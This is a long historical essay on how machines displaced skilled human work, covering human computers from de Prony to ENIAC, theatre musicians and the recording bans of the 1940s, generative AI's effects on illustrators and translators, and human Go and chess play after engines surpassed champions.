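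Once the work consisted of additions, Babbage thought a machine could do it. He asked his readers to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, that each strike the number their hand points to. Their hands start at 1, 3 and 2. Each stroke of B moves A's hand forward by one, and each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one. When someone sets off A, B and C in turn, A strikes 1, B moves A's hand to 4, and C moves B's hand to 5. In the next three rounds, A strikes 4, 9 and 16. Babbage's Difference Engine was to do this with gears. *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age*, by the historian David Alan Grier (2001), reports Babbage's claim that the machine would have cut de Prony's workforce from ninety-six to twelve. He never completed it, and people went on doing the additions for another century.

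### From home piecework to the computing room

Most nineteenth-century computing was less like a factory than de Prony's. The people who did the calculations for the British Nautical Almanac, a book of tables that sailors used to find their position, at first worked at home. Each of these "computers" received printed forms and instructions, and calculated a whole month of tides or positions of the Moon. A second computer calculated the same month, and a "comparer" looked for disagreements.

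William Dunkin, a former miner, calculated tables for the Nautical Almanac at home in Cornwall until 1831, when the Almanac moved its computing to a London office. He was the only person computing from home who moved with it. For the rest of his life he regretted losing his home and independence, as many handloom weavers would have if they had gone to work in a mill.

Dunkin discouraged his sons from becoming computers, but in 1838 the seventeen-year-old Edwin started at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich. On his first day he sat on a high chair in front of a huge book of printed forms from eight in the morning until eight at night, with an hour off for dinner. The Astronomer Royal, George Airy, cut the computers' day from eleven hours to eight that year. The year before, computers had protested against a proposal to add an hour to finish the calculations for Halley's comet, saying their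 normal hours were long enough for such "oppressive and tedious" work. Many of Airy's boys soon left, but Edwin, who also took his turn observing at night, eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society.

The Harvard Observatory began hiring young women as computers in 1876, and observatories in Greenwich and Paris were doing so by the 1890s. Some of the women had advanced training in astronomy or mathematics. Daston finds that employers liked them chiefly because their labor was cheap.

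At first, calculating machines changed who did the work but didn't eliminate it. Around 1930 the Nautical Almanac's superintendent, L. J. Comrie, brought in adding machines and punched-card equipment. Before then, a human computer named W. F. Doaken was told to "Do the Moon Transit", and four or five months later he handed over pages ready for the printer. With the machines, six or seven people did the job by following 100 to 120 sets of instructions, and preparing the work for them took up 20 or 30 per cent of the whole calculation. This was deskilling much as Braverman described it, because Comrie planned the work and other people carried it out.

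Comrie wanted cheaper staff than "the old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms". The Almanac hired about six unmarried women who had passed an examination in English, arithmetic, general knowledge and mathematics. Civil service rules barred it from hiring married women. Comrie's estimate for one set of tables of the Moon implies that the women who punched the cards would have earned about £78 a year each. That job was expected to cost £607, compared with £500 a year by the old method, because they had to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. Overall, though, the new methods cost at least a fifth less.

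### How calculation lost its standing

Daston argues that between about 1800 and 1970 people stopped thinking of calculation as an intellectual activity. Admirers of Euler, Gauss and Ampère had cited the men's childhood feats of mental arithmetic as early signs of genius. By the late nineteenth century, lightning calculators were performing in variety shows, and psychologists insisted that few of them had any gift for mathematics. In the 1890s the French psychologist Alfred Binet tested one of them against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat him at multiplying small numbers, but he beat all four at longer problems.

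In Daston's account, this decline began before machines did any of the calculating. De Prony had divided calculation into steps so simple that it seemed to need no thought, and Babbage inferred that a machine could do it. When reliable machines arrived, people concluded that human calculators had been doing mechanical work all along, and hardly anyone thought the machines were intelligent.

Calculation had lost standing, but it had not become much easier, and it still took a great deal of concentration. A typist could let her mind wander as she typed, but the operator of a calculating machine had to check it constantly. French psychologists who studied railway clerks in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, and thought that nobody could keep up the necessary attention without rest. The head of accounting at one French railway was obsessed with efficiency, yet he limited his card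 punchers to six and a half hours a day, for no more than fourteen days in a row each month.

Daston is persuasive about the change, but machinery and the division of labor were probably not its only causes. Some mathematicians had looked down on long calculations well before de Prony. In 1758 the mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut and two friends, Joseph Lalande and Reine Lepaute, spent nearly five months calculating when Halley's comet would pass closest to the Sun. Their prediction was off by thirty-one days. Grier relates that Jean d'Alembert, a rival mathematician, called the work "more laborious than deep". The standing of calculation also depended on who did it, and by the 1930s it was usually women or people who badly needed a job.

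### Skill and fellowship among the computers

In 1938 the Works Projects Administration, an American government agency that created jobs for unemployed people, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. The project became the largest human computing group, with about 450 computers at its peak. Grier (1998) points out in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration* that earlier groups had mostly used well-educated assistants who could work independently, while this one used unskilled labour. It also had to employ as many people as possible, so most of them worked by hand.

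NIST's *Prehistory*, an account by the American standards agency, describes how the work was divided among the human computers. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils. A sign on the wall stated that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. If a sum mixed the colours, they handed the sheet to Group 2.

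Gertrude Blanch, who planned the calculations, had a doctorate in mathematics from Cornell and had been keeping the books for a hat shop. In an interview for Washington Technology's *Survival Guide* (2005), Grier said that the people in charge were women, Jews, black people and disabled people with advanced degrees, whom nobody would hire as mathematicians during the Depression.

Blanch knew that two people who do a calculation the same way tend to make the same mistake, so she looked for errors by taking differences. If someone writes 17 instead of 16 in a table of squares, the second differences around it, which should all be 2, come out as 2, 3, 0, 3 and 2, making the error easy to find.

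The project's good results did little for its reputation. According to *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America, one member of the National Academy of Sciences reasoned that mathematicians are successful and the poor are not, so the poor are not scientists. He wanted the government to spend the money on fellowships instead, which might have supported thirty students. Visitors watched the computing floor at work, then went home and set up something similar without ever crediting Blanch.

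She and her colleagues nevertheless built something like a craft community. They held seminars at lunch. Former members of the project edited and largely wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which may have sold more copies than any other mathematics book. Elsewhere, Mary Clem, a computer at Iowa State with only a high-school education, invented her own "zero checks" to catch errors, according to The Christian Science Monitor. By the 1940s computers had a journal for sharing methods and lists of mistakes in published tables.

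It is harder to know what the work meant to the hundreds of people who only added. Grier, in *How the Industrial Revolution invented modern computing*, describes industrial workers as becoming skilled at their own steps without necessarily understanding the science behind them, which seems to fit the adders too. Some at the Tables Project obstructed the calculations, and a handful cared more about forming a union.

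The women who calculated artillery tables for the American army during the Second World War did much more demanding work. Jennifer Light's *When Computers Were Women* (1999) describes about two hundred of them. Kathleen McNulty had just finished a mathematics degree, but the army classed her job as "subprofessional". She had to calculate a shell's position at every tenth of a second of its flight, allowing for gravity, air pressure and temperature. The equation took about fifteen multiplications and a square root. The shell wobbled near the speed of sound, so she might have to switch to hundredths of a second. She checked her results every four lines with Simpson's rule, a formula for estimating the area under a curve.

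Employers knew how good such women were. A 1942 memorandum from the government's aeronautics laboratory recorded the engineers' admission that the women calculated faster and more accurately than they did. The engineers felt that repetitive calculation wasted their own education, but nobody seems to have worried that it wasted the women's, although most of the army's computers were also college graduates. The women's low standing is therefore poor evidence of how much skill the work took.

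Members of the Women's Army Corps who trained as computers in Philadelphia had forty hours of classes a week, and some apparently wrote a comic song about the training, with verses on mathematics, hairstyles and hurried lunches. The song is good evidence of fellowship among them, though weaker evidence that they enjoyed the arithmetic.

### When electronic machines arrived

In 1945 the army picked six of its best computers to program ENIAC, an electronic machine that engineers were building to calculate the same tables. The women learned how it worked from wiring diagrams, and could trace a fault almost to a single vacuum tube. Light thinks this can hardly be called deskilling. She is right about these six, but they were a small fraction of the two hundred. When the army showed ENIAC to the press in 1946, its press releases did not mention the women, and the *New York Times* reported that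 the machine had solved in fifteen seconds a problem that would have kept "a trained man" busy for weeks.

Many wartime human computers lost their jobs before an electronic machine could replace them. The government closed most of its wartime research projects, and those that remained often gave mathematical jobs to men leaving the forces. Women with mathematics degrees mainly became teachers or went to work for insurance companies and other businesses. The Tables Project had already shrunk in 1943, when the relief agency withdrew, but the project found enough military work to survive the war.

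Electronic computers replaced the remaining groups of human computers. Grier reports that some of these workers learned to operate the machines and others checked programs by redoing the calculations by hand, but it is unclear how many found such work. By the 1960s, machines were doing almost all large calculations. A review of Grier's book for the MAA describes the closing of the computing offices as the end of "a whole segment of the scientific community".

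### What mathematicians lost and gained

Mathematicians lost much less. They had been handing long calculations to boys, women and the unemployed for generations, so the machines mostly replaced other people. Mathematicians still chose the problems, devised the methods and judged the results, and few of them counted adding among the internal goods of mathematics. Arithmetic is a doubtful precedent for the AI proofs of 2026, because mathematicians had never tried to get rid of proving theorems.

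Mathematicians may have lost some familiarity with numbers. As a teenager, Gauss studied tables of prime numbers and guessed how quickly the primes thin out, which he might not have done if he had spent less time with figures. But machines have also given them far more numbers to look at. Around 1960, Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used an early computer in Cambridge to count solutions to certain equations, and the results led them to one of the best-known conjectures in number theory.

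The more definite loss was a way into science for people who had few others. The astronomer Simon Newcomb had largely taught himself mathematics when he became a computer for the American Nautical Almanac at twenty-two, and he later called the job his "birth into the world of sweetness and light". Maria Mitchell calculated for the same almanac from home and became the first professor of astronomy at Vassar College. A computer who worked at the army's proving ground during the First World War recalled that, for years afterwards, most of the important American mathematicians had trained there. Such careers were always exceptional, and expanding universities later trained far more mathematicians than the computing rooms had. But universities expected students to arrive with qualifications, whereas Edwin Dunkin earned a wage at Greenwich from his first day.

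## Recorded music, generated pictures and the people who made them by hand

Most people who play music have never earned money from it, whereas few human computers did arithmetic for pleasure outside work. A machine that makes music can therefore affect amateurs as well as professionals, and so can software that draws or writes.

### Sousa's warning

John Philip Sousa, the American bandleader who composed "The Stars and Stripes Forever", worried mostly about how mechanical music would affect amateurs. In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) attacked the phonograph and the player piano, which played itself from a roll of perforated paper. He claimed that working-class Americans owned more pianos, violins, guitars and banjos than the rest of the world combined, and that these instruments gave work to many teachers. He predicted that children would stop practising once they could hear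 music at home without doing so. Amateurs would then disappear, followed by the teachers who depended on them, until there was "only the mechanical device and the professional executant".

Sousa also thought that much of the socializing around music would disappear. Parents who used to send for a teacher when the neighbours' child began lessons would now buy a player piano to compete. At a country dance, people talked while the band rested, but a machine could play all night. He doubted that anyone could learn from a recording, because a student needed a "living, breathing example". He conceded that the machines gave some pleasure to families who had no time to learn an instrument.

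Sousa admitted to a personal interest. American law gave composers nothing when a company sold their tunes on rolls or records, and Congress was considering a bill to change that. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"*, places the article within the campaign for the copyright law that Congress passed in 1909. Modern writers have often called Sousa a hypocrite because his own band made many recordings. Those recordings don't make his forecast wrong, but they suggest that he objected less to the machines than to their makers' refusal to pay him.

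### Theatre orchestras

Professional players were the first to lose their jobs in large numbers, though Sousa had expected them to survive. According to the union journal International Musician (1931), the American Federation of Musicians had about 140,000 members, of whom about 60,000 made their living from music alone. Until early 1928, about a third of these worked in theatres, where silent films needed live music. Theatre work had grown with the film industry, so many of these jobs were quite new, as many of the handloom weavers' jobs had been.

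Sound film allowed the machine that showed the picture to play the music too. American theatres had 140 sound projectors in August 1927, the year *The Jazz Singer* was released. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 theatres had sound. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) measured the effect on theatre musicians by counting those who paid a 2 per cent union tax on their income. The number fell by about half, from 19,780 in 1928–29 to 9,795 two years later.

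The largest theatres kept their orchestras of 50 to 75 players, who also gave concerts and accompanied variety acts. Musicians lost their jobs at cinemas that showed only films, where between one and seven had played. The Depression began in the same years and must account for some of the lost jobs. But these cinemas were hiring projectionists, because a sound projector usually needed two licensed men instead of a man and a boy. The big cinema chains claimed they had added more projectionists than they had dismissed musicians.

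The new jobs went to other people. A projectionist in New York earned at least $85 a week. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film, repeats the Bureau's account of a pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small theatre and lost his job in October 1930. He took a civil service examination as a translator, and his family sometimes did not know where the next day's food would come from. According to the same book, songwriters did very well, and Fox paid George and Ira Gershwin $100,000 for their first sound picture.

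Musicians in San Francisco sued unsuccessfully to stop cinemas from using sound projectors without also employing musicians. In 1930 the national union ran newspaper advertisements with a robot as the villain, and Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* reproduces them. The New York branch picketed cinemas and handed out placards calling for "living music". Local 802's *Musicians vs the Talkies* recounts that the branch told the *New York Times* its members had lost their jobs "not by machine" but because owners wanted larger profits.

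Owners wanted larger profits, but audiences also liked the new sound films. In July 1929 an executive at Fox said that cinemas were doing 30 per cent more business than the year before. In a small town, people who had listened to one pianist could now hear a studio orchestra. Blind people could enjoy the cinema for the first time, but deaf people lost the printed dialogue that had let them follow a film.

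### The recording ban of 1942–44

James Petrillo, a Chicago trumpeter who became president of the musicians' union in 1940, thought that recording put musicians in a worse position than other workers. He argued that the iceman had not built the refrigerator that replaced him, and that only in music did "the workman create the machine which destroys him". Musicians made the records, and a radio station that owned enough of them no longer needed a band.

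Petrillo first tried to keep records off the radio, but a court ruling in 1940 held that musicians had no rights over a record once someone had bought it. So on 1 August 1942 the union's members stopped recording. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) describes how the companies relied on recordings they had stockpiled. The country was at war, and more than 70 per cent of people in a Gallup poll wanted the ban to end, but Petrillo ignored an order from the National War Labor Board and a request from President Roosevelt. Decca, which had fewer recordings in reserve, gave in first, and RCA and Columbia followed in November 1944.

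The companies agreed to pay the union a fee on every record they made. According to Motion Picture Herald (1944), the fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 25-cent record to two cents on a $2 record, or 1 per cent of the price in both cases. The money went into a union fund that hired musicians for free concerts in parks, schools and hospitals. The fund collected about $4.5 million in total and paid 45,000 musicians about $100 each. Congress made the arrangement illegal in 1947. The union stopped recording again in 1948 and won a separate trust fund, which still exists.

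Mars, a lawyer for the union's New York branch, calls the first strike an overwhelming success. Jay Berliner, who began session work in the early 1960s, disagreed in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). The players who made the records gave up more than three years of recording work during the two bans, and the royalties went to other people, most of whom earned their living outside music. Berliner cites a 1956 *Reader's Digest* article that put the previous year's payments at $2,080,000, shared among 179,000 people, or $11.60 each. Recording musicians in Los Angeles eventually sued the union and formed a rival one, then rejoined in 1961 in return for half the money.

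Petrillo had a reasonable argument for paying musicians who were not on the records. Records had put them out of work, while the studio players still had jobs. But $11.60 a year could not replace a job, and money spread so thinly kept hardly anyone in the profession.

The Music Performance Trust Fund gave about $4.57 million in grants and supported 4,728 free performances in the year to April 2025, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). The grant total is higher than the figure in the 1956 article, but after seventy years of inflation it is worth roughly a fifth as much.

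### What became of Sousa's predictions

Sousa was wrong to think recordings would discourage people from learning to play. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself as a teenager by playing along with records, and later generations of guitarists did the same. Recordings let them learn from musicians they could never have met. Amateur playing also survived. American schools started thousands of bands between the wars, and rock and roll records led many teenagers to buy guitars.

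He was closer to the truth about the piano at home. American piano production peaked in 1909 and fell steeply in the 1920s, when families were buying gramophones and radios. Nobody counted how many people sang around the piano or played at local dances, so it is hard to say how much of this casual music disappeared.

He had the danger to professionals almost backwards. The theatre jobs never came back, while a few performers could now sell to the whole country. Gallup, the polling company, has described recording as a technology that created new markets while concerts stayed central to artistic life. That is a fair description of music as a whole and of what listeners gained, but it leaves out the musicians who lost their jobs, such as the pianist who took the civil service examination.

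### Early evidence from freelance platforms

Generative AI, software that produces pictures or text from a written request, became widely available in 2022. Economists looked for its effects on freelancing websites, where clients post short jobs, because these sites record every job and payment.

Most of the studies compare two kinds of work before and after a tool appeared. Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 800 afterwards, while jobs that AI could not do fell from 1,000 to 950. Judging by the second group, 50 of the writing jobs would have been lost without ChatGPT, so its estimated effect is the loss of the other 150. The method works only if demand for the two kinds of work would have changed in the same way without the tool.

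*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several studies. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual jobs, and postings for image creation by 17 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell sharply, most of all for short jobs.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also covers a study that found much smaller losses for each freelancer. After ChatGPT's release, people in writing-related work had 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 per cent less. Both findings can be right, because Demirci and colleagues counted the work on offer, and some freelancers stopped looking for it, which left more for those who stayed. The review also reports that the number of active freelancers fell, though more slowly than the number of jobs. Translators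 who stayed completed fewer tasks and earned less.

A good reputation seems to have given little protection. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), top-rated freelancers fared no better than others and may have lost more. Perhaps clients had paid them extra for reliable, competent work, which the software now offered cheaply.

All of this is early evidence, mostly from 2022 and 2023, and the tools have improved a great deal since then.

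Sousa's fear about amateurs has some support in a study of Pixiv, a Japanese website where many people share drawings they make for fun. Kim, Jin and Lee, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators' posts got fewer bookmarks after the launch of an AI image generator. People who drew characters from series that attracted many AI pictures, such as Pokémon, cut their uploads the most. Others avoided the tags that AI pictures used, or drew characters from a wider range of series. The illustrators who uploaded less may still have been drawing.

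### Commissions and pay in 2025 and 2026

The Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, received 549 replies to a survey in 2026. The Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported the results in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). Forty-six per cent of respondents had lost work because a client chose generative AI, compared with 32 per cent in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past year. Among those who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the lost income, more than half put it at £2,500 or more for the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

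The jobs that remained had changed as well. Clients had sent 62 per cent of respondents AI-generated pictures as part of a brief, and had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw one. An illustrator who redraws a client's AI picture no longer decides what to draw. The glass workers Ruskin described were in a similar position, though they did not have to correct a machine's work.

The survey probably overstates how many illustrators have lost work. Anyone in the trade could answer, and those who had lost commissions had more reason to. The invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, also mentioned reduced fees and imitation of artists' styles before anyone answered. The rise since 2025 is more credible, because much the same people were presumably keen to reply in both years. The association also blamed a weak economy and long-standing cuts to creative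 budgets.

Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports on about 600 replies from the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers. Fifty-eight per cent had lost commissions to AI, the same share as in 2025, but their average loss had risen from about £14,400 to £34,900. Yet PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent. Some photographers may have overestimated their losses, since they can only guess what they would have earned without AI. A few very successful members can also raise an average, and the survey missed photographers who had already left the association.

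Full-time illustrators may be coping better than part-time ones. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) describes a survey in which median earnings rose for full-time illustrators in Britain and America but fell for part-timers. Children's publishing still looked strong.

Clementine Collett's 2025 report for the University of Cambridge, *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, surveyed 258 published novelists in Britain. Thirty-nine per cent said that AI had already reduced their income, often from the other writing that supported their novels. Translators were affected earlier, and 36 per cent of those in a Society of Authors survey in January 2024 said they had already lost work to generative AI. Translation agencies also send out machine drafts for correction, for which they pay less per word than for a full translation. To keep her income, a translator paid by the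 word must work fast enough to make up for the lower rate, as Bolton's weavers had to.

Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job postings for creative professionals rose over six months, and concluded that AI was redistributing work instead of replacing people. But Adobe sells AI image tools, and six months is a short time. More importantly, most illustrators are freelance, so job postings are a poor measure of their work. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI* found that exposure to AI was more clearly linked to artists' hours than to their earnings. Artists may have been trying more versions of each piece for the same money.

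Many of these people use AI themselves. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, describes an "adoption bind" in which they rely on the same tools that clients could use instead of hiring them. A freelancer who refuses to use AI is slower than her competitors, but one who uses it may get less practice at her craft. *From Producing to Validating* argues that this loss of skill and the fall in pay make each other worse.

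### What a human label is worth

Some artists hope that people will pay more for work by a person, and experiments offer some support for this. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar ran six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued pictures labelled as AI-made less than those labelled as human-made, even when they could not tell the two kinds apart. The human artist also seemed more creative when a picture labelled as human-made appeared next to one labelled as AI-made.

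Other studies have also found that people rate work lower when they believe AI made it. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) used only AI-generated pictures and labelled some of them at random as human work. People rated the pictures with the human label higher, particularly for profundity and worth. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers could tell whether a poem was by a human or AI only 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Readers preferred the AI poems when they did not know which was which, but gave lower ratings to poems they believed came from AI, whoever had written them.

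So the premium comes from the label, and an artist can collect it only if buyers believe the label. These experiments also measured opinions more than spending. Whether the premium can pay an artist's wages depends on how many people share the cost of the work.

Suppose a café owner needs a picture for a flyer. AI can make one for £5, and she is willing to pay an illustrator twice as much, or £10. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (Cowan, 2026) reports a 2026 survey of 380 illustrators in which only 21 per cent felt fairly paid. Scott, in *The 21% Who Feel Paid, and What They Have in Common*, puts that group's day rate at £450, far more than the café owner's £10.

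A publisher can spread the cost much further. If it pays an illustrator £10,000 for a picture book that sells 100,000 copies, the pictures cost 10p a copy, and most parents would pay 10p more for pictures by a person. If the book sells only 1,000 copies, the pictures cost £10 a copy.

Axel Scheffler, who illustrated *The Gruffalo*, is one of the more fortunate illustrators. The book had sold more than 13.5 million copies by 2019. In September 2026, when he published another Gruffalo book with the writer Julia Donaldson, Scheffler told the BBC that AI-generated images were "worrying". SmarterArticles' *Who Draws the Next Gruffalo* (2026) argues, surely correctly, that he had little to fear for himself and was speaking for less successful illustrators.

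Artists can collect the premium without being famous. Many illustrators sell prints at conventions or draw private commissions, and their customers often want work by a particular artist. William Morris's handmade goods also sold, though mostly to rich buyers. This trade can probably support more than a few stars, but it is much smaller than the market for flyers, logos and stock pictures, where few buyers ever cared who drew them.

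In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, the illustrator Cedric Hohnstadt expects clients with small budgets to move to AI, and points out that young artists used to build a portfolio and learn to deal with clients by doing those jobs. A premium for well-known names does not help artists who are just starting out.

### Training on artists' work

To train an image generator, developers typically take a captioned picture, cover it with random noise and have the model predict the noise. They then adjust the numbers inside the model to make its next prediction slightly better. They repeat this with an enormous number of pictures, many of them from the web. Most developers did not ask the artists first. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 98 per cent of respondents thought that companies should have to ask.

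Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* quotes a supporter of a report by several British creators' organisations as saying that AI had left creators "pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". Petrillo made the same complaint about records competing with the musicians who played on them, but those musicians had agreed to record and were paid for the session.

The usual reply is that every artist learns by studying other people's pictures, and nobody expects an art student to pay for having looked at a Picasso. Copyright protects particular works, not styles. An American judge, William Alsup, accepted much of this in June 2025, in a case that authors had brought against Anthropic. He compared their complaint to objecting to schools teaching children to write well because the children might later write competing books. Two days later another judge, Vince Chhabria,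 rejected the comparison in a case against Meta. Teaching children, he wrote, is nothing like building a product with which one person can generate countless competing works. Chhabria still ruled for Meta, because the authors had given him little evidence that the company had harmed their sales.

Chhabria's point seems stronger for anyone worried about artists' livelihoods. An art student needs years to learn from other people and then produces a few pictures a week. She also joins the community she learned from, where she may buy other artists' work, recommend them for jobs and teach younger ones. It made sense for artists to let students learn from them for free because they got something back.

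When Sousa was writing, an American appeals court had just ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of a tune, because people did not read it as they would read sheet music. The composers lost in the Supreme Court too, but Congress changed the law in 1909. Under the new law, once a composer had allowed one recording of a tune, anyone else could make another by paying two cents a copy. The High Court in London faced a similar question in November 2025, when it ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it did not store them.

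That solution would be hard to apply to AI. A piano roll contains one tune by a known composer, while a generated picture may draw on millions of other pictures. If developers put £1 billion into a fund and divided it equally among two billion training pictures, artists would receive 50p per picture. A levy on AI companies could instead pay artists who had lost work, much as Petrillo's fund paid musicians. It would face Berliner's objection that the money was going to people who had not made the pictures.

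Some photographers have stopped showing their work. In the Association of Photographers' survey, the number of pictures publicly visible on members' websites had fallen by 46 per cent. The association put this down mainly to fear that AI companies would take the pictures.

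## Chess and Go after machines beat the champions

Machines now play chess and Go far better than any human, yet people still play both games, and sponsors and spectators still pay for human contests. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three.

Computers took almost twenty years longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. There are far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, and programmers struggled to write down how a strong player judges a position. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to judge positions from 30 million recorded moves and millions of games against itself. In March 2016, it won four games out of five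 in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world (Wikipedia, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). In May 2017, it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

Lee resigned as a professional in November 2019, aged 36. He had won 18 international competitions, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained that he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). He thought his one win against AlphaGo had probably come from a bug in the program.

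### Training with engines

Before strong programs existed, professionals learned new ideas by studying the best players' tournament games and discussing them with each other, according to *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020). A great player's opinion could settle an argument. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives the example of an opening move that became popular around 1990 and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play.

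Since 2017, anyone with a good computer has been able to consult a program, known as an engine, that plays Go better than Go Seigen did. The player enters a position, and the engine lists possible moves with an estimate of the chance of winning after each. She chooses one, enters her opponent's likely reply and checks again, until she has a branching set of answers to memorise. A free engine called KataGo also estimates how many points ahead the leading player is. The American Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Frank Lantz interviewed for *Go Lives*, thinks the points estimate made KataGo much more useful for study, because people judge a game by counting points.

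Chess grandmasters prepare in much the same way, often with paid assistants, and may play their first twenty moves from memory. Some dislike this enough to play a version of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row. It has 960 starting positions, too many for anyone to prepare thoroughly.

Engines also changed what players considered good style. In January 2017, AlphaGo played 60 online games against leading professionals under the name "Master". Very early in a game, it often placed a stone on the third line in from both edges of a corner, a move people had usually saved for later. The World of Chinese's *The Alpha and Omega of Go* (2017) reports that players at first thought the program had lost its mind, but it won all 60 games. Four months later, Ke Jie tried the move against AlphaGo, and the audience in the commentary room gasped. Morse thinks the engines' main lesson was that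 a player can break off any standard sequence early if another part of the board matters more.

Teachers are no longer the authority on which move is best, but they still explain why, because the Go program KataGo can show that a move loses four points without giving a reason a beginner could use. The move it ranks highest may also work only if the player finds a difficult follow-up thirty moves later, so a teacher may sensibly recommend a lower-ranked one.

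A less obvious loss is the conversation after the game. Beheim notes that strong players usually go over a finished game together and compare their ideas, but an engine can settle most of their disagreements in seconds, which gives them less reason to talk. But players never invited to the best study groups can now get advice as good as anyone's. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, points out that in 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament. Engines may have helped her, though one final is weak evidence.

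Cheating became much easier. A professional may need a machine's help at only one critical moment in a game. Korea's professional association suspended a thirteen-year-old player for a year in 2020 for using an engine in an online tournament. In 2025 the Chinese association banned a professional for eight years for consulting an engine on a phone during a national championship.

To catch cheats, chess websites compare a suspect's moves with an engine's choices and with what players of that strength usually find. Training with engines complicates this, because honest players memorise many of the engine's moves. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, matches the AI's choice more than 37 per cent of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*.

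### Better moves and more similar games

Human play improved after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths examined 5.86 million moves from the first sixty moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. If those chances were 49 per cent and 52 per cent, the player's move was three percentage points worse than KataGo's.

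After strong engines arrived, the average move improved by about 0.60 points. Each player makes thirty of the sixty moves studied, so the gain would add up to about 18 points against an opponent who played as people did before. Novel moves, which made a game differ from every earlier game on record, also became more common, and their quality rose by a further 0.52 points.

Scientific American reports that the researchers tested whether players were memorising the engines' recommendations and found that memorisation could not account for all of the improvement. But a move that is new to tournament play may still have come from KataGo during the player's preparation, so the study is good evidence that professionals play better but weaker evidence that they have become more inventive.

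Professional Go players copy a good deal from AI. *PGD* (2022), an analysis of a large collection of professional games, found that after 2016 players chose the AI's preferred move far more often in the first fifty moves. The increase was much smaller later in the game, when players are usually in positions they have never studied.

*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the novelty of a single work from diversity, which is how much many works differ from one another. If a hundred professionals learn the same surprising move from KataGo in the same month, their games will all be novel compared with last year's, but also more alike.

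Beheim measured diversity in 118,348 human games played between 1600 and 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. His records contain 256 pairs of first moves, allowing for the symmetry of the board, but the eight most popular account for 90 per cent of games. Because a simple count would not reflect this concentration, he calculated an effective number of openings, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), where *p* is each opening's share of the games. Two openings give an effective number of 2 if they are equally popular, but about 1.4 if one of them has 90 per cent of the games.

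By this measure, diversity was high in the early 1980s and fell to low points in 1996 and 2012, both before AlphaGo. It rose moderately when strong engines appeared. Openings changed unusually fast around 2018, but the pace returned to its earlier level within a few years. Beheim links the long decline to many small groups of players merging into a few large ones, so that a successful idea could reach everyone before rival ideas had time to develop.

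Beheim's results are compatible with the copying that *PGD* found because the two studies looked at different parts of the game. Players can keep choosing among the same few ways to start and then follow KataGo's recommendations for the next forty moves. His evidence indicates that AI didn't cause the long decline in variety, but it is little help in judging whether games have become more alike after the first few moves.

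Professionals also play more complicated positions than they used to. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how closely different parts of the board depend on one another. They added a stone at random to a position and recorded how it changed KataGo's forecasts of who would control each area. When the forecasts for many areas shift together, one move can affect several fights at once. They did this for games from 1980 to 2026, with about 150 games for each four-year period. The measure began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its old level. Amateur games score lower as the players get stronger, so greater skill alone does not explain the rise among professionals.

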